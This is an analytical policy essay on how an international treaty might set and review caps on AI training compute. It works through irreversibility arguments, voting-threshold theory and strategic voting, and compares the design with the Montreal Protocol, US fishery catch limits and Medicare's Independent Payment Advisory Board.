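The Iran case shows that an automatic default can succeed legally and still have limited effect. Most governments recognise the restored sanctions, and each one that enforces them makes trade somewhat harder for Iran, even if Russia and China do not take part. Compute caps depend more on the participation of the leading powers. If one of the two leading AI powers declared a scheduled cut void, its developers could continue with the largest training runs in the world, even if every other country complied.

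## Which mistakes does the rule prevent, and which does it cause?

A compute cap can be too loose, so that someone can lawfully train a dangerous model, or too tight, so that it forbids training that would have done more good than harm. The combined rule mainly guards against loose caps. Speeding up the fall takes eight of the fifteen votes but stopping it takes ten, so a cap that has become too tight tends to stay that way. The rule makes sense only if loose caps do much more damage than tight ones, or damage that nobody can repair.

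### Is a loose cap harder to undo?

A standard economic argument for caution about irreversible choices comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In it, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness before anyone knows how much it is worth. The owner can still develop wild land next year, but can't turn developed land back into wilderness. If the owner will know more by then, waiting has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out, even if the owner doesn't mind taking risks.

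Suppose a developer asks to train a much larger model. With 90% probability the model is safe and brings benefits worth 10 a year for two years, in some common unit. With 10% probability it does harm worth 75 a year over the same period. If nobody can stop the harm once the model exists, training it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3. That is better than never training it, but waiting is better still if reviewers will find out within a year whether the model is safe. They will then allow it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

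Waiting is better here only if both conditions hold. If reviewers could shut down a harmful model after a year, going ahead at once would be worth 10.5, more than waiting. If they learned nothing during the year, waiting would only postpone the same gamble.

Barnett gives reasons to think the harm would be hard to stop. A trained model is a file, and the largest open ones take up about a terabyte, so a government that deletes its copy can't prove to a rival that no other copies exist. Barnett considers fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates the training of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett gives continued algorithmic progress the same rating, because researchers can't unlearn a better method, but rates a state's refusal to admit inspectors as reversible.

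This argument applies only if the cap is loose enough to allow such a model. If the dangerous level were 10^27 FLOP in starting-year terms, a cap that had drifted from 10^25 to 10^26 would have done little lasting damage, and eight members could correct it. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and Barnett thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

A critic can reply that tight caps also do permanent damage. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A patient who dies in year three because researchers lacked a better model gains nothing from a higher cap in year four. Some safety researchers may also need powerful models to study, and a team that breaks up for lack of them may never re-form. The OECD says of policy in general that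 the costs of a restriction, and the benefits it gives up, can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents.

The critic is right that these losses are permanent, and the example counts them by treating the first year's benefits as lost if we wait. But once someone discovers the mistake, raising a cap that was too tight stops further losses, while lowering one that was too loose doesn't if a dangerous model already exists. The benefits can still be large enough to justify the risk. If a safe model were worth 17 a year instead of 10, going ahead at once would be slightly better than waiting.

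It is also unclear how much reviewers would learn by waiting. Gundlach and colleagues note that methods that work best at large scale can look unremarkable in small experiments, so limits on compute make them harder to discover. Reviewers who forbid large runs may therefore be waiting for evidence that only such runs can produce. They could still learn from safety research on existing models, but the case for delay is weaker if that research stalls.

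### What a wrong schedule costs

If the cap falls by a factor of three each year while efficiency grows by a factor of g, then after t years the cap is too loose by a factor of (g/3)^t. When g is below three, this factor is less than one and the cap is too tight.

| True yearly growth in efficiency | Error after one year | Error after five years | Time until the error is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
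| 1.6-fold | 1.9 times too tight | 23 times too tight | 3.7 years |
| Twofold | 1.5 times too tight | 8 times too tight | 5.7 years |
| Threefold | None | None | Never |
| Fivefold | 1.7 times too loose | 13 times too loose | 4.5 years |
| Tenfold | 3.3 times too loose | 410 times too loose | 1.9 years |

The early errors are small compared with the disagreement among researchers about g. If efficiency is growing fivefold a year, the cap is 1.7 times too loose after one year, and reviewers could easily attribute the gap to measurement error. After three years it is 4.6 times too loose, which is harder to dismiss, and eight members can vote to tighten it. If efficiency is growing only twofold a year, the cap is 3.4 times too tight after three years, and eight members who see this need two more votes to loosen it.

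The floor limits how tight the cap can become. If efficiency doubles each year, the cap in the model clause reaches its floor of 10^22 FLOP after 6.3 years, by which point it is about 13 times too tight. The cap then stays fixed while efficiency keeps doubling, so the error shrinks and is gone by year ten. Nothing similar limits how loose the cap can become. This favours making cuts to the cap easy, although ten years is a long time to wait for the error from an overly strict cap to disappear.

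### Would a cap slow the progress it is meant to offset?

The cap itself may change g, because researchers need computation to test new methods. Two studies suggest different answers about how much.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 improvements used in pretraining two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computation used in the original paper's experiments for each one. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is 1/250 of the floor in the model clause. Nine of the improvements needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

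A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the 36, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Both limits are stricter than they sound, because the catalogue counts all of a paper's experiments toward the limit. The model clause applies to each run separately, so a developer could make a thousand runs just below the cap.

The other study ties progress much more closely to compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use METR's measure of capability, which is how long a software task an AI agent can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time the task takes a human. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while spending on compute grew at a steady rate. In their model, capability depends on effective compute, and researchers find better methods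 by running experiments. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case a steady rate of discovery requires more and more experiments.

It follows that, in the long run,

growth rate of efficiency = constant × growth rate of experimental compute.

If all research and training compute grows half as fast, capability also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and project that agents will first succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029.

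The studies conflict over whether researchers can manage with small experiments. The catalogue shows that many individual discoveries took little compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input that matters, so better ideas or more staff can't make up for a shortage. They relax this assumption in an appendix, giving researchers' labour about two thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth then reduces capability growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same figures, if experimental compute stopped growing but staff numbers still rose 1.6-fold a year, efficiency would keep improving about 1.35-fold a year.

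Neither study is conclusive. The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. It also counts every improvement equally, so half the listed improvements could account for much more or less than half the progress. In the catalogue, the compute used to develop new improvements grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continued, the typical one would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Whitfill and colleagues rely on years in which compute, staff and capability all grew together, so it is hard to tell what would happen if only compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

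The two studies may conflict less than they appear to if the cap applies only to single runs. Whitfill and colleagues' model depends on total research compute, which such a cap doesn't limit. One estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A developer under a cap could use even more compute for small experiments, and both studies would then predict continued progress.

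The stronger reason to expect a slowdown is the evidence that the most valuable algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues think that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress for this reason. The more the cap slows progress, the more a schedule based on the earlier rate will overtighten it. For example, if efficiency grew threefold a year before the treaty but only 1.5-fold a year under it, a schedule that still assumed threefold growth would leave the cap 32 times too tight after five years.

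Drafters could allow for a slowdown by making the schedule gentler over time. The cap might fall threefold a year for the first two years and twofold a year after that, unless eight members voted to keep the steeper rate. But this would be risky if the slowdown never came. Whitfill and colleagues estimate past growth at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If the cap fell threefold a year for five years, it would end up nine times too tight at the low end of that range, or 290,000 times too loose at the high end.

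### How small cuts pile up

Even if the schedule is exactly right, a review that tightens more easily than it loosens can push the cap too low. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year, as the drafters assumed, but reviewers can only estimate that growth roughly. In half of the years they estimate too high, and eight members vote for an extra 1.5-fold cut. In the other half they estimate too low, and the members who want to loosen the cap fall short of the ten votes they need.

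After ten years, the reviewers will typically have made five extra cuts, leaving the cap 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6 times too low. There is a 17% chance of seven or more cuts, which would make it at least 17 times too low. This can happen even if the reviewers are unbiased and each cut is a reasonable response to that year's estimate, because the rule acts on errors that favor a lower cap and discards those that favor a higher one.

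If the same ordinary majority could also loosen the cap by a factor of 1.5, many of the errors would cancel. The cap would still drift, typically staying within a factor of about 3.6 of the right level after ten years, but it would be as likely to be too high as too low.

The floor again limits the damage. With an extra cut every other year, the cap in the model clause reaches its floor of 10^22 FLOP after about 5.3 years instead of 6.3. The problem would be worse under a treaty with a slower schedule or a lower floor, because extra cuts would have more years to accumulate.

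A better remedy is for reviewers to estimate the total efficiency gain since the treaty's base year, rather than the gain in the past year, and to cut the cap only if it is too high for that total. Suppose the true gain after two years is ninefold but the reviewers estimate 13.5-fold. They lower the cap from 1.1 × 10^24 to 7.4 × 10^23, about two-thirds of the correct level. If they overestimate by the same factor a year later, the cap will already be as low as their estimate requires, so they will leave it alone.

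If the schedule is right, the excess under this method can't be larger than the largest single error. If the errors are typically around 1.5-fold in either direction, the largest overestimate in ten years will usually be a little under twofold, much better than 7.6-fold. This depends on reviewers measuring the total directly, because errors accumulate if they calculate it by multiplying their yearly estimates together.

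Efficiency gains are difficult to measure directly because the result depends on the baseline reviewers choose. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an old type of network, and nothing when compared with a more recent transformer. A treaty should therefore name a training recipe from the base year as the baseline. Inspectors could have a laboratory train models with that recipe and with the best current one, and compare the compute each needs to reach the same scores. These runs should use nearly as much compute as the cap allows, since small runs may understate the gain.

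Errors would also not accumulate if each extra cut only brought forward the next January's fall in the cap, because each cut would lapse unless members voted for another.

### How many votes should loosening take?

Voting theory can say how large a majority should be, at least in a simple case. Suppose n reviewers vote on whether to loosen the cap, and loosening is either safe or unsafe. Each reviewer is right with probability p, whichever is true, and their errors are independent. If y reviewers vote yes and the rest vote no, the result multiplies the odds that loosening is safe by

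(p / (1 − p))^(2y − n).

When p is 0.7, each yes vote multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each no vote divides them by 7/3. A vote of ten to five leaves a margin of five, so it multiplies the odds by (7/3)^5, or about 69. A vote of nine to six multiplies them by only about 13.

The required majority also depends on how likely loosening was to be unsafe before anyone voted, and on how bad each mistake would be. Let

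K = (prior odds that loosening is unsafe) × (cost of loosening wrongly / cost of refusing wrongly).

If safe and unsafe are equally likely, and loosening wrongly costs 20 times as much as refusing wrongly, K is 20. The body should loosen the cap when the evidence from the votes is stronger than K. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

y > n/2 + ln K / (2 ln(p / (1 − p))).

This is a special case of a theorem in Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984). With fifteen reviewers, p = 0.7 and K = 20, the right-hand side is 9.3, so loosening should take ten votes. The table gives the range of K for which each majority is best, and how often each would be wrong if p were 0.7.

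| Votes to loosen | Best K if p = 0.6 | Best K if p = 0.7 | Best K if p = 0.8 | Unsafe loosening passes | Safe loosening fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7–1.5 | 0.4–2.3 | 0.25–4 | 5% | 5% |
| 9 | 1.5–3.4 | 2.3–13 | 4–64 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 10 | 3.4–7.6 | 13–69 | 64–1,024 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 11 | 7.6–17 | 69–377 | 1,024–16,384 | 0.07% | 48% |
| 12 | 17–38 | 377–2,050 | 16,384–262,144 | 0.01% | 70% |

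Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten makes an unsafe loosening about fourteen times less likely to pass, but a safe one more than five times as likely to fail. Whether this is worthwhile depends on K, and irreversible harm alone doesn't make K large. In the earlier example, the prior odds that the model was unsafe were one to nine. The harm was valued at 150, and the year of benefits lost through a wrong refusal at 10. K is then only 1.7, so an ordinary majority of eight would be the right threshold.

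With the same odds, ten votes would be right if the harm equaled about 114 to 620 years of benefits. Twelve would be right only if it equaled at least 3,400 years. These numbers will seem modest to someone who thinks a loose cap could lead to human extinction, but absurdly high to someone who expects a serious but limited accident. Delegates who argue over ten votes or twelve are therefore disagreeing about how large the harm would be, which the formula can't settle.

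By the same reasoning, if safe and unsafe are equally likely and leaving the cap too loose is twenty times as harmful as making it too tight, six votes should be enough to tighten it, rather than eight. Requiring eight makes sense only if members think beforehand that an extra cut is probably unnecessary, at odds of between about 9 to 1 and 47 to 1. That is reasonable if they trust the schedule. If they don't, the reasons for making the cap hard to loosen also support letting a minority tighten it.

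Nitzan and Paroush's *Are qualified majority rules special?* also shows that the best majority depends on the number of voters, as well as their ability and the bias towards the status quo. In the formula, the number of votes needed is half the membership plus a fixed number set by K, which doesn't grow with the size of the body. With K = 20 and p = 0.7, a body of 30 should need 17 votes to loosen the cap, but a two-thirds rule would require 20. If the treaty fixes the majority as a fraction, admitting new members will make the cap harder to loosen, even if no one decided that it should be.

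How often the body votes also matters. If members could reconsider a refusal only every five years instead of every year, a wrong refusal would do about five times as much harm. K would fall from 20 to 4, and nine votes would be enough. Annual votes justify a stricter rule, but they also give an unsafe proposal more chances to pass. If errors were independent from year to year, an unsafe loosening with a 0.4% chance of passing in any one year would have a 3.6% chance over ten years.

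All of this assumes that reviewers are equally good. Nitzan and Paroush prove that when they aren't, the best rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the reviewer's probability of being right. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time should count for more than five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. Governments are unlikely to accept a public ranking of their experts. Nobody has measured how often experts are right about compute caps, so the value of 0.7 is only an illustration.

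### When reviewers share the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors is probably the least realistic, because reviewers would read the same few studies of algorithmic progress, many by the same people. Anson Ho, for example, wrote or co-wrote the work behind the threefold, sixfold and tenfold estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024, so even rival researchers may depend on the same poor data.

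Suppose the fifteen reviewers rely on five independent studies, with three reviewers following each one, and each study has a 70% chance of being right. Loosening the cap takes ten votes, so at least four studies must favor it. An unsafe loosening then passes 3% of the time, up from 0.4% with independent reviewers, and a safe one fails 47% of the time, up from 28%. A unanimous vote is only as convincing as a ten-to-five vote among independent reviewers, because it reflects five independent findings instead of fifteen.

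Requiring more votes to loosen the cap is a poor remedy. A unanimity rule would pass an unsafe loosening only 0.2% of the time, but it would block a safe one 83% of the time. More independent evidence would reduce both errors. The review body could pay several teams to measure efficiency separately, require reviewers to record their own estimates before they meet, and make developers disclose how much compute they used for recent models. It could also choose members from different fields, but that would help only if they didn't all consult the same paper.

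Shared errors can also lead to needless cuts, because one influential study that overstates progress may persuade eight members at once. So members should be slower to make a permanent cut if the apparent majority for it rests on a single result.

### When reviewers vote against their own judgement

The formula also assumes that reviewers vote for what they believe. They may have good reason not to, even if they all want the same outcome. A reviewer's vote changes the result only when the other votes are one short of the required majority, so a careful reviewer will consider what such a split would imply about the others' opinions.

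Suppose a reviewer thinks loosening is unsafe, and she sits on a fifteen-member body that needs twelve votes to loosen the cap. Her vote matters only if exactly eleven of the other fourteen vote yes. If they are voting honestly, eleven opinions in favour and four against, including hers, multiply the odds of safety by 377. That is far more than enough if K is 20, so she should vote yes despite her own opinion. But the other reviewers can reason in the same way, and if they do, a yes vote is no longer much evidence that loosening is safe.

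*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict, a rule meant to protect innocent defendants even if more guilty ones go free. In the model, strategic voting can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

This reasoning implies that requiring twelve votes from the review body instead of ten could achieve almost nothing. With p = 0.7 and K = 20, if reviewers vote strategically, those who think loosening is unsafe still vote for it about 17% of the time in equilibrium. The next table compares the results.

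| Rule and behaviour | Unsafe loosening passes | Safe loosening fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 votes, honest | 0.4% | 28% |
| 12 votes, honest | 0.01% | 70% |
| 12 votes, strategic | 0.3% | 53% |

The stricter rule with strategic voting prevents barely more unsafe decisions than the ten-vote rule with honest voting, but it blocks nearly twice as many safe ones.

Under the ten-vote rule, a reviewer with the same doubts has no reason to hide them. Her vote matters only if nine of the others vote yes and five vote no. Counting her doubts, nine favorable opinions and six unfavorable ones multiply the odds of safety by only 13, which is less than K, so she should vote no. More generally, *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) explains that when members are equally able, honest voting is rational only if the required majority is the best one for their situation.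 It also shows that when abilities differ, even the best rule that weights all votes equally can give some of the least able members a reason to vote against their own opinion.

Requiring more votes to loosen the cap therefore doesn't necessarily make the rule safer. If members believe the rule is stricter than the risks justify, some may compensate in their votes. They may also compensate in the estimates they publish, for example by reporting slower progress than they expect, which would make the reviews less useful for every later decision.

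Real reviewers would talk before they voted, so they would have less need for this kind of guesswork. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the jury models, and is more favourable to unanimity. A review body would be closer to that version, since its members could discuss the evidence and vote again the following autumn. If they agree about how bad each mistake would be, they can simply tell one another what they think.

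Delegates who disagree about those costs have less reason to be candid. One who cares mostly about catastrophe may exaggerate the rate of progress, and another who represents a large developer may play it down. Publishing each reviewer's estimate, with the data and method behind it, would make both distortions easier to catch and let outsiders check a few years later which reviewers had been right.

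## Has giving experts power in one direction worked elsewhere?

Three policies outside AI resemble one-way review. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, scheduled a cut in ozone-destroying chemicals and required a large supermajority to stop it. American fisheries law lets scientists set a ceiling on each year's catch, and the councils that manage the fisheries can set limits below that ceiling but not above it. The Independent Payment Advisory Board, which Congress created in 2010, could cut Medicare spending but not raise it.

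The treaty and the fisheries law are still in force. Congress abolished the board in 2018, before it had a single member.

### A scheduled cut that was hard to stop

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the early 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigeration and foams, might be destroying it. The Montreal Protocol's original limits, listed in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 2*, froze each developed country's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989. Consumption then had to be 20% below that level from July 1993 and 50% below it from July 1998.

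The 50% cut would go ahead unless two thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two thirds of CFC consumption, decided otherwise. Making the limits stricter also took two thirds of the countries voting, but they had to represent only half of consumption.

A group of countries that used 40% of the world's CFCs could have stopped the others from cancelling the 1998 cut, because cancelling it required the support of countries with two thirds of consumption and the others had only 60%. The group could not have blocked stricter limits, which required the support of countries with only half of consumption. The combined rule for a compute cap has the same structure but makes tightening easier, since it requires eight votes out of fifteen, while the treaty's two-thirds majority would require ten.

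The clause was never really tested. New evidence soon after the signing confirmed that chlorine and bromine compounds were depleting ozone (Talbot, *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*). The parties tightened the schedules in 1990 and 1992, and developed countries had to give up CFCs by 1996 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Montreal Protocol MOP 19*, 2007), more than two years before the 50% cut was due. The clause shows that governments will sign a default of this kind, but not that the default would hold if a determined majority opposed it.

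### Tightening without ratification

A 1990 amendment published by UNEP also changed the vote needed for stricter limits, removing the test based on consumption. Under the current version of UNEP's *Article 2*, countries must seek consensus first. If that fails, a change needs the support of two thirds of the countries voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest.

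Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. By September 2007, 59 of the 191 parties had still not ratified the amendment agreed in Beijing in 1999, so tightening without ratification saves years.

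Even so, an adjustment takes about a year, because countries must also see a proposal six months before they vote on it. If training efficiency grew tenfold a year, a fixed compute cap would in effect loosen about tenfold during that wait. A compute treaty that copied the procedure would need scheduled cuts to the cap during the delay.

Under the Montreal Protocol, three panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology every four years. The member countries base changes to the treaty's limits on these assessments, but the experts can't change a limit themselves. The treaty is therefore better evidence for scheduled cuts informed by science than for giving experts the deciding votes.

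The most ambitious adjustment sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were temporary replacements for CFCs. The technology panel recommended the change, and the parties agreed to it in September 2007. The next table shows what changed for developing countries, using UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* and a comparison by EFCTC, a fluorocarbon industry association.

| Developing countries' HCFC limits | Before | After |
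|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2015 level | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Freeze at the baseline | 2016 | 2013 |
| Cut by 2015 | None | 10% |
| Cut by 2020 | None | 35% |
| Cut by 2025 | None | 67.5% |
| Cut by 2030 | None | 97.5% |
| Complete phase-out | 2040 | 2040 |

From 2016 to 2039, the old schedule would have let a developing country use a total of 24 times its yearly baseline. The new schedule allows about 8.7 times the baseline, nearly two thirds less. It also uses an earlier baseline, which reduced the total further if the country's use was still growing. Developed countries gave up less, since their cut for 2010 rose only from 65% to 75%.

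In return, developing countries got a promise in the decision that the treaty's Multilateral Fund would have enough money to meet their agreed extra costs. Governments had pledged over $2 billion to the fund since 1990. At the meeting, China had pointed to a lack of alternative technologies, and Brazil had stressed that a faster phase-out depended on funding. The side that wanted a stricter limit could reach a large majority because it could offer the other side funding.

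### Does the treaty forbid loosening?

Under the treaty's text, the parties can loosen the shared limits as well as tighten them. They may decide on "further adjustments and reductions", and an adjustment takes the same majority in either direction. A single country may also adopt stricter measures at home.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol loosened their HCFC limits on a small scale in Quito in 2018. The 2007 deal had allowed developed countries 0.5% of their HCFC baseline from 2020 to 2030 for servicing existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* added servicing existing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines, and treating burns with medical aerosols. The parties also gave themselves the power to permit any other use they agree is essential, with no numerical limit. UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* cites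 a technology panel report that some of these needs would continue after 2020.

Each of these changes permits something the earlier schedule would have prohibited, so the combined rule would have required the supermajority for all of them. The limits have mostly moved in one direction because governments wanted them to, so we can't infer much from the treaty's success about what a formal obstacle to loosening would add.

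Exemptions can loosen a limit without changing its schedule, as happened with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical" uses with no technically or economically feasible alternative. In November 2003, the parties couldn't agree on the exemptions and called the treaty's first extraordinary meeting. The following March, they allowed exemptions for 2005, with new production capped at 30% of the 1991 level. Users who needed more had to draw on stockpiles.

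In the first year of the supposed phase-out, the limit on new production was 30% instead of zero. The parties then failed to finish the exemptions for 2006 and needed a second extraordinary meeting. By 2007, delegates were celebrating significant reductions in the exemptions, but in 2018 they were still considering requests for 2019 and 2020, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018).

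The exemptions might have shrunk more slowly if they had lasted longer. Each covered only a year or two, so users who wanted another had to make their case again, and without an agreement the limit went back to zero. The United States proposed exemptions lasting several years, but in 2005 the parties put off considering the idea.

Exemptions are more dangerous for a compute cap than for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Each tonne of those chemicals adds to the damage, so a limit that still allows 30% of the old production prevents most of the harm. But a single exempt training run could produce the model that the cap was meant to prevent.

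### A ceiling on the catch

Congress passed the Magnuson-Stevens Act in 1976 to manage fishing in federal waters. Regional councils, whose members include fishermen, recommend limits for each species. Overfishing continued for decades, and in 2006 Congress required annual catch limits that cannot exceed what scientists recommend, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Setting Annual Catch Limits* (2012).

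NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency that oversees the system, explains the steps in *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, the level above which fishing would deplete the stock. A committee of scientists then recommends a lower figure to allow for uncertainty. The council sets the year's catch limit at or below that figure. If the overfishing limit is 1,000 tonnes and the committee subtracts 200 for uncertainty, the council may set any catch limit up to 800 tonnes.

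Councils can set a stricter limit than the scientists' maximum, but they often choose the maximum, so in practice the scientists frequently set the limit.

This system gives experts more power than the Montreal Protocol does, but it doesn't make loosening harder when the evidence supports it. Councils can't set catch limits above the committee's figure, which can rise or fall with the evidence. If a new survey finds more fish and the committee raises its figure to 900 tonnes, the council can raise the catch limit too. Applying the same rule to a compute cap would help to stop small cuts from piling up.

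A compute treaty could borrow the idea. A technical panel would publish the highest safe cap each year, and governments could choose that cap or a lower one by an ordinary vote. Governments would then fight over who sits on the panel. One that wanted a looser cap would try to appoint experts who believed algorithmic progress was slow.

The allowance for uncertainty would also have to be large. Anson Ho's 80% interval for yearly growth in training efficiency runs from twofold to fiftyfold. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, a panel that accepted only a 10% chance of falling behind would plan for fiftyfold growth. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would then fall to the model clause's floor of 10^22 in less than two years. If efficiency had really grown only threefold a year, the cap would by then be about 140 times lower than it needed to be.

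The catch limits took effect in every federally managed fishery by the end of 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ending Overfishing and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters*. Pew said in July 2012 that the scientific ceiling had put the country's stocks "on the path to sustainability", but the limits had covered every fishery for only about six months. Even a recovery wouldn't by itself show that the ceiling was responsible, because the same law requires councils to rebuild depleted stocks, usually within ten years, and fish numbers also depend on water temperature and habitat.

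There is better evidence that the rule can survive opposition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization Issues for the Magnuson Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act*, strict limits can hurt fishing businesses and coastal towns in the short run, and members of Congress introduced more than 30 bills to amend parts of the law over three Congresses, though not all of them concerned catch limits. The limits were still one of the law's three main elements in 2025, according to the campaign group Ocean Conservancy (2025).

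One likely reason is that the people who make the sacrifice can also benefit from it. A fishing town that gives up some of its catch this year may catch more in five years. A developer that gives up a training run gets no similar benefit, unless the delay makes later models safe enough to sell.

### A board that could only cut

Congress was still postponing Medicare's automatic cuts to doctors' fees when it set up the Independent Payment Advisory Board. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), the president was to nominate fifteen experts to the board, and the Senate was to confirm them.

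Each year, Medicare's chief actuary would project the growth in spending per patient, averaged over five years, and compare it with a target based at first on inflation and later on growth in national income per head. If projected growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose savings. The health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed a law to replace them, and any replacement had to save at least as much. Waiving that requirement normally took 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

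The board couldn't ration care, restrict benefits or charge patients more, so its main option was to cut what Medicare paid doctors, insurers, drug companies and other providers.

The law also required the health secretary to write a proposal if the board failed to make one that was due. Opponents therefore couldn't stop the cuts just by blocking appointments to the board, which is how the United States stopped appeals at the World Trade Organization.

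The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1190 Protecting Seniors’ Access to Medicare Act of 2015* (2015) called the Medicare board's arrangement "essentially a one-sided bet". The office's main forecast for 2022 put spending growth 0.3 percentage points below the target, so the board would not have to make cuts. But it would have to if growth exceeded the target, and nothing would happen if growth was lower than forecast. The office therefore expected the board to save an average of $625 million that year across the possible outcomes. For 2022 to 2025, it expected savings of $7.1 billion, although its main forecast called for a cut only in 2025.

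Extra cuts could pile up under a compute cap with one-way review for the same reason.

The board never had to act, and neither Barack Obama nor Donald Trump nominated anyone to it. In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish it, and Congress did so the following February, as AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) reported.

### Did its powers kill it?

In *Failure to Launch*, Cost and Herzberg (2017) blame the board's design. Its cuts would have hurt doctors and other providers in every part of the country, while the benefits would have been distant and spread thinly. Almost every member of Congress would therefore have had a reason to oppose it, and opponents could block the board by refusing to staff it.

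They contrast this with the commission that chose military bases to close in 1988, 1991, 1993 and 1995. Congress had to accept or reject each list as a whole. The closures hurt only a few districts, so most members could vote for them without angering their own voters.

The board drew more hostility than the money at stake can explain. When Congress created it, the Congressional Budget Office expected it to save $15.5 billion from 2015 to 2019, about 0.4% of Medicare's spending. Yet more than 500 health organisations signed a letter calling for its repeal. Spatz, writing after the repeal, attributed the hostility partly to a belief that Congress should not give away its power over Medicare's rules. Oberlander (2017), in *Technocratic Dreams, Political Realities*, notes that even some Democrats who supported the wider health law were wary of an unelected board.

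The Congressional Research Service has a simpler explanation, that the seats stayed empty because the board had nothing to do. In the actuary's 2017 figures, spending per patient was growing by an average of about 2.2% a year, below the target of about 2.9%. McDonough (2017), a former Senate adviser who worked on the health law, thinks politics mattered too. Obama knew that Senate Republicans would block any nominee to what critics called a "death panel", and had little reason to fight over a board that wasn't needed yet.

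Partisanship is another possibility. Cost and Herzberg argue that the rules favoured the Democrats' approach to Medicare, because the board could cut payments but couldn't turn the programme into the fixed contribution towards private insurance that many Republicans wanted. This helps explain Republican opposition, but not why Democrats also sponsored repeal bills.

Low spending growth probably explains the board's empty seats better than the supposed veto, since the health secretary would have had to make any required cuts even with no board members. But low growth can't explain why Congress abolished the board before it had cut anything. The most convincing explanation is that the board had the power to act without Congress. Because nobody ever used that power, the case doesn't show whether the cuts would have lasted.

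The House had already weakened the board's legal protection. On its opening day in 2013, 2015 and 2017, it adopted rules that set aside the board's special procedures, and adopting them took only a simple majority. A compute cap's protection could be weakened in the same way if eight members could rewrite the review body's rules of procedure, so changing the supermajority requirement should take at least as many votes as loosening the cap.

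A compute cap looks more like the base closures in that its direct costs would fall on a few developers in a few countries, so most members could vote for it without hurting companies at home. But a country that lost its largest training runs could leave the treaty, an option with no equivalent for a district that lost its base.

### Substitutes, measurements and past data

When governments restricted CFCs, manufacturers could keep selling refrigerators by switching to other gases. Methyl bromide was harder to give up because some farmers had no good alternative, and exemptions continued for more than a decade. The contrast suggests that having substitutes mattered at least as much as the voting rule.

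The closest substitute for training compute is a better algorithm, which works as well for AI developers as new refrigerants did for manufacturers. New refrigerants did less damage to the ozone layer, but a model that reaches the same capabilities with less compute is just as dangerous. Specialised models for medicine or driving would be better substitutes, although nobody knows how much of the demand for general-purpose models they could meet.

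Ozone is also easier to monitor than AI training. In 2018, the treaty's scientists reported an unexpected rise in global emissions of CFC-11, a gas that countries should have stopped producing. They could detect the rise because the gas spreads through the atmosphere wherever someone releases it, while a secret training run leaves no such trace. Scientists can also measure the ozone layer itself, and the United Nations (2018) reported that it was healing and should recover by around mid-century. Reviewers of a compute cap would have no similar sign of success, since a year without a catastrophe might only mean that the cap was too strict or the world was lucky.

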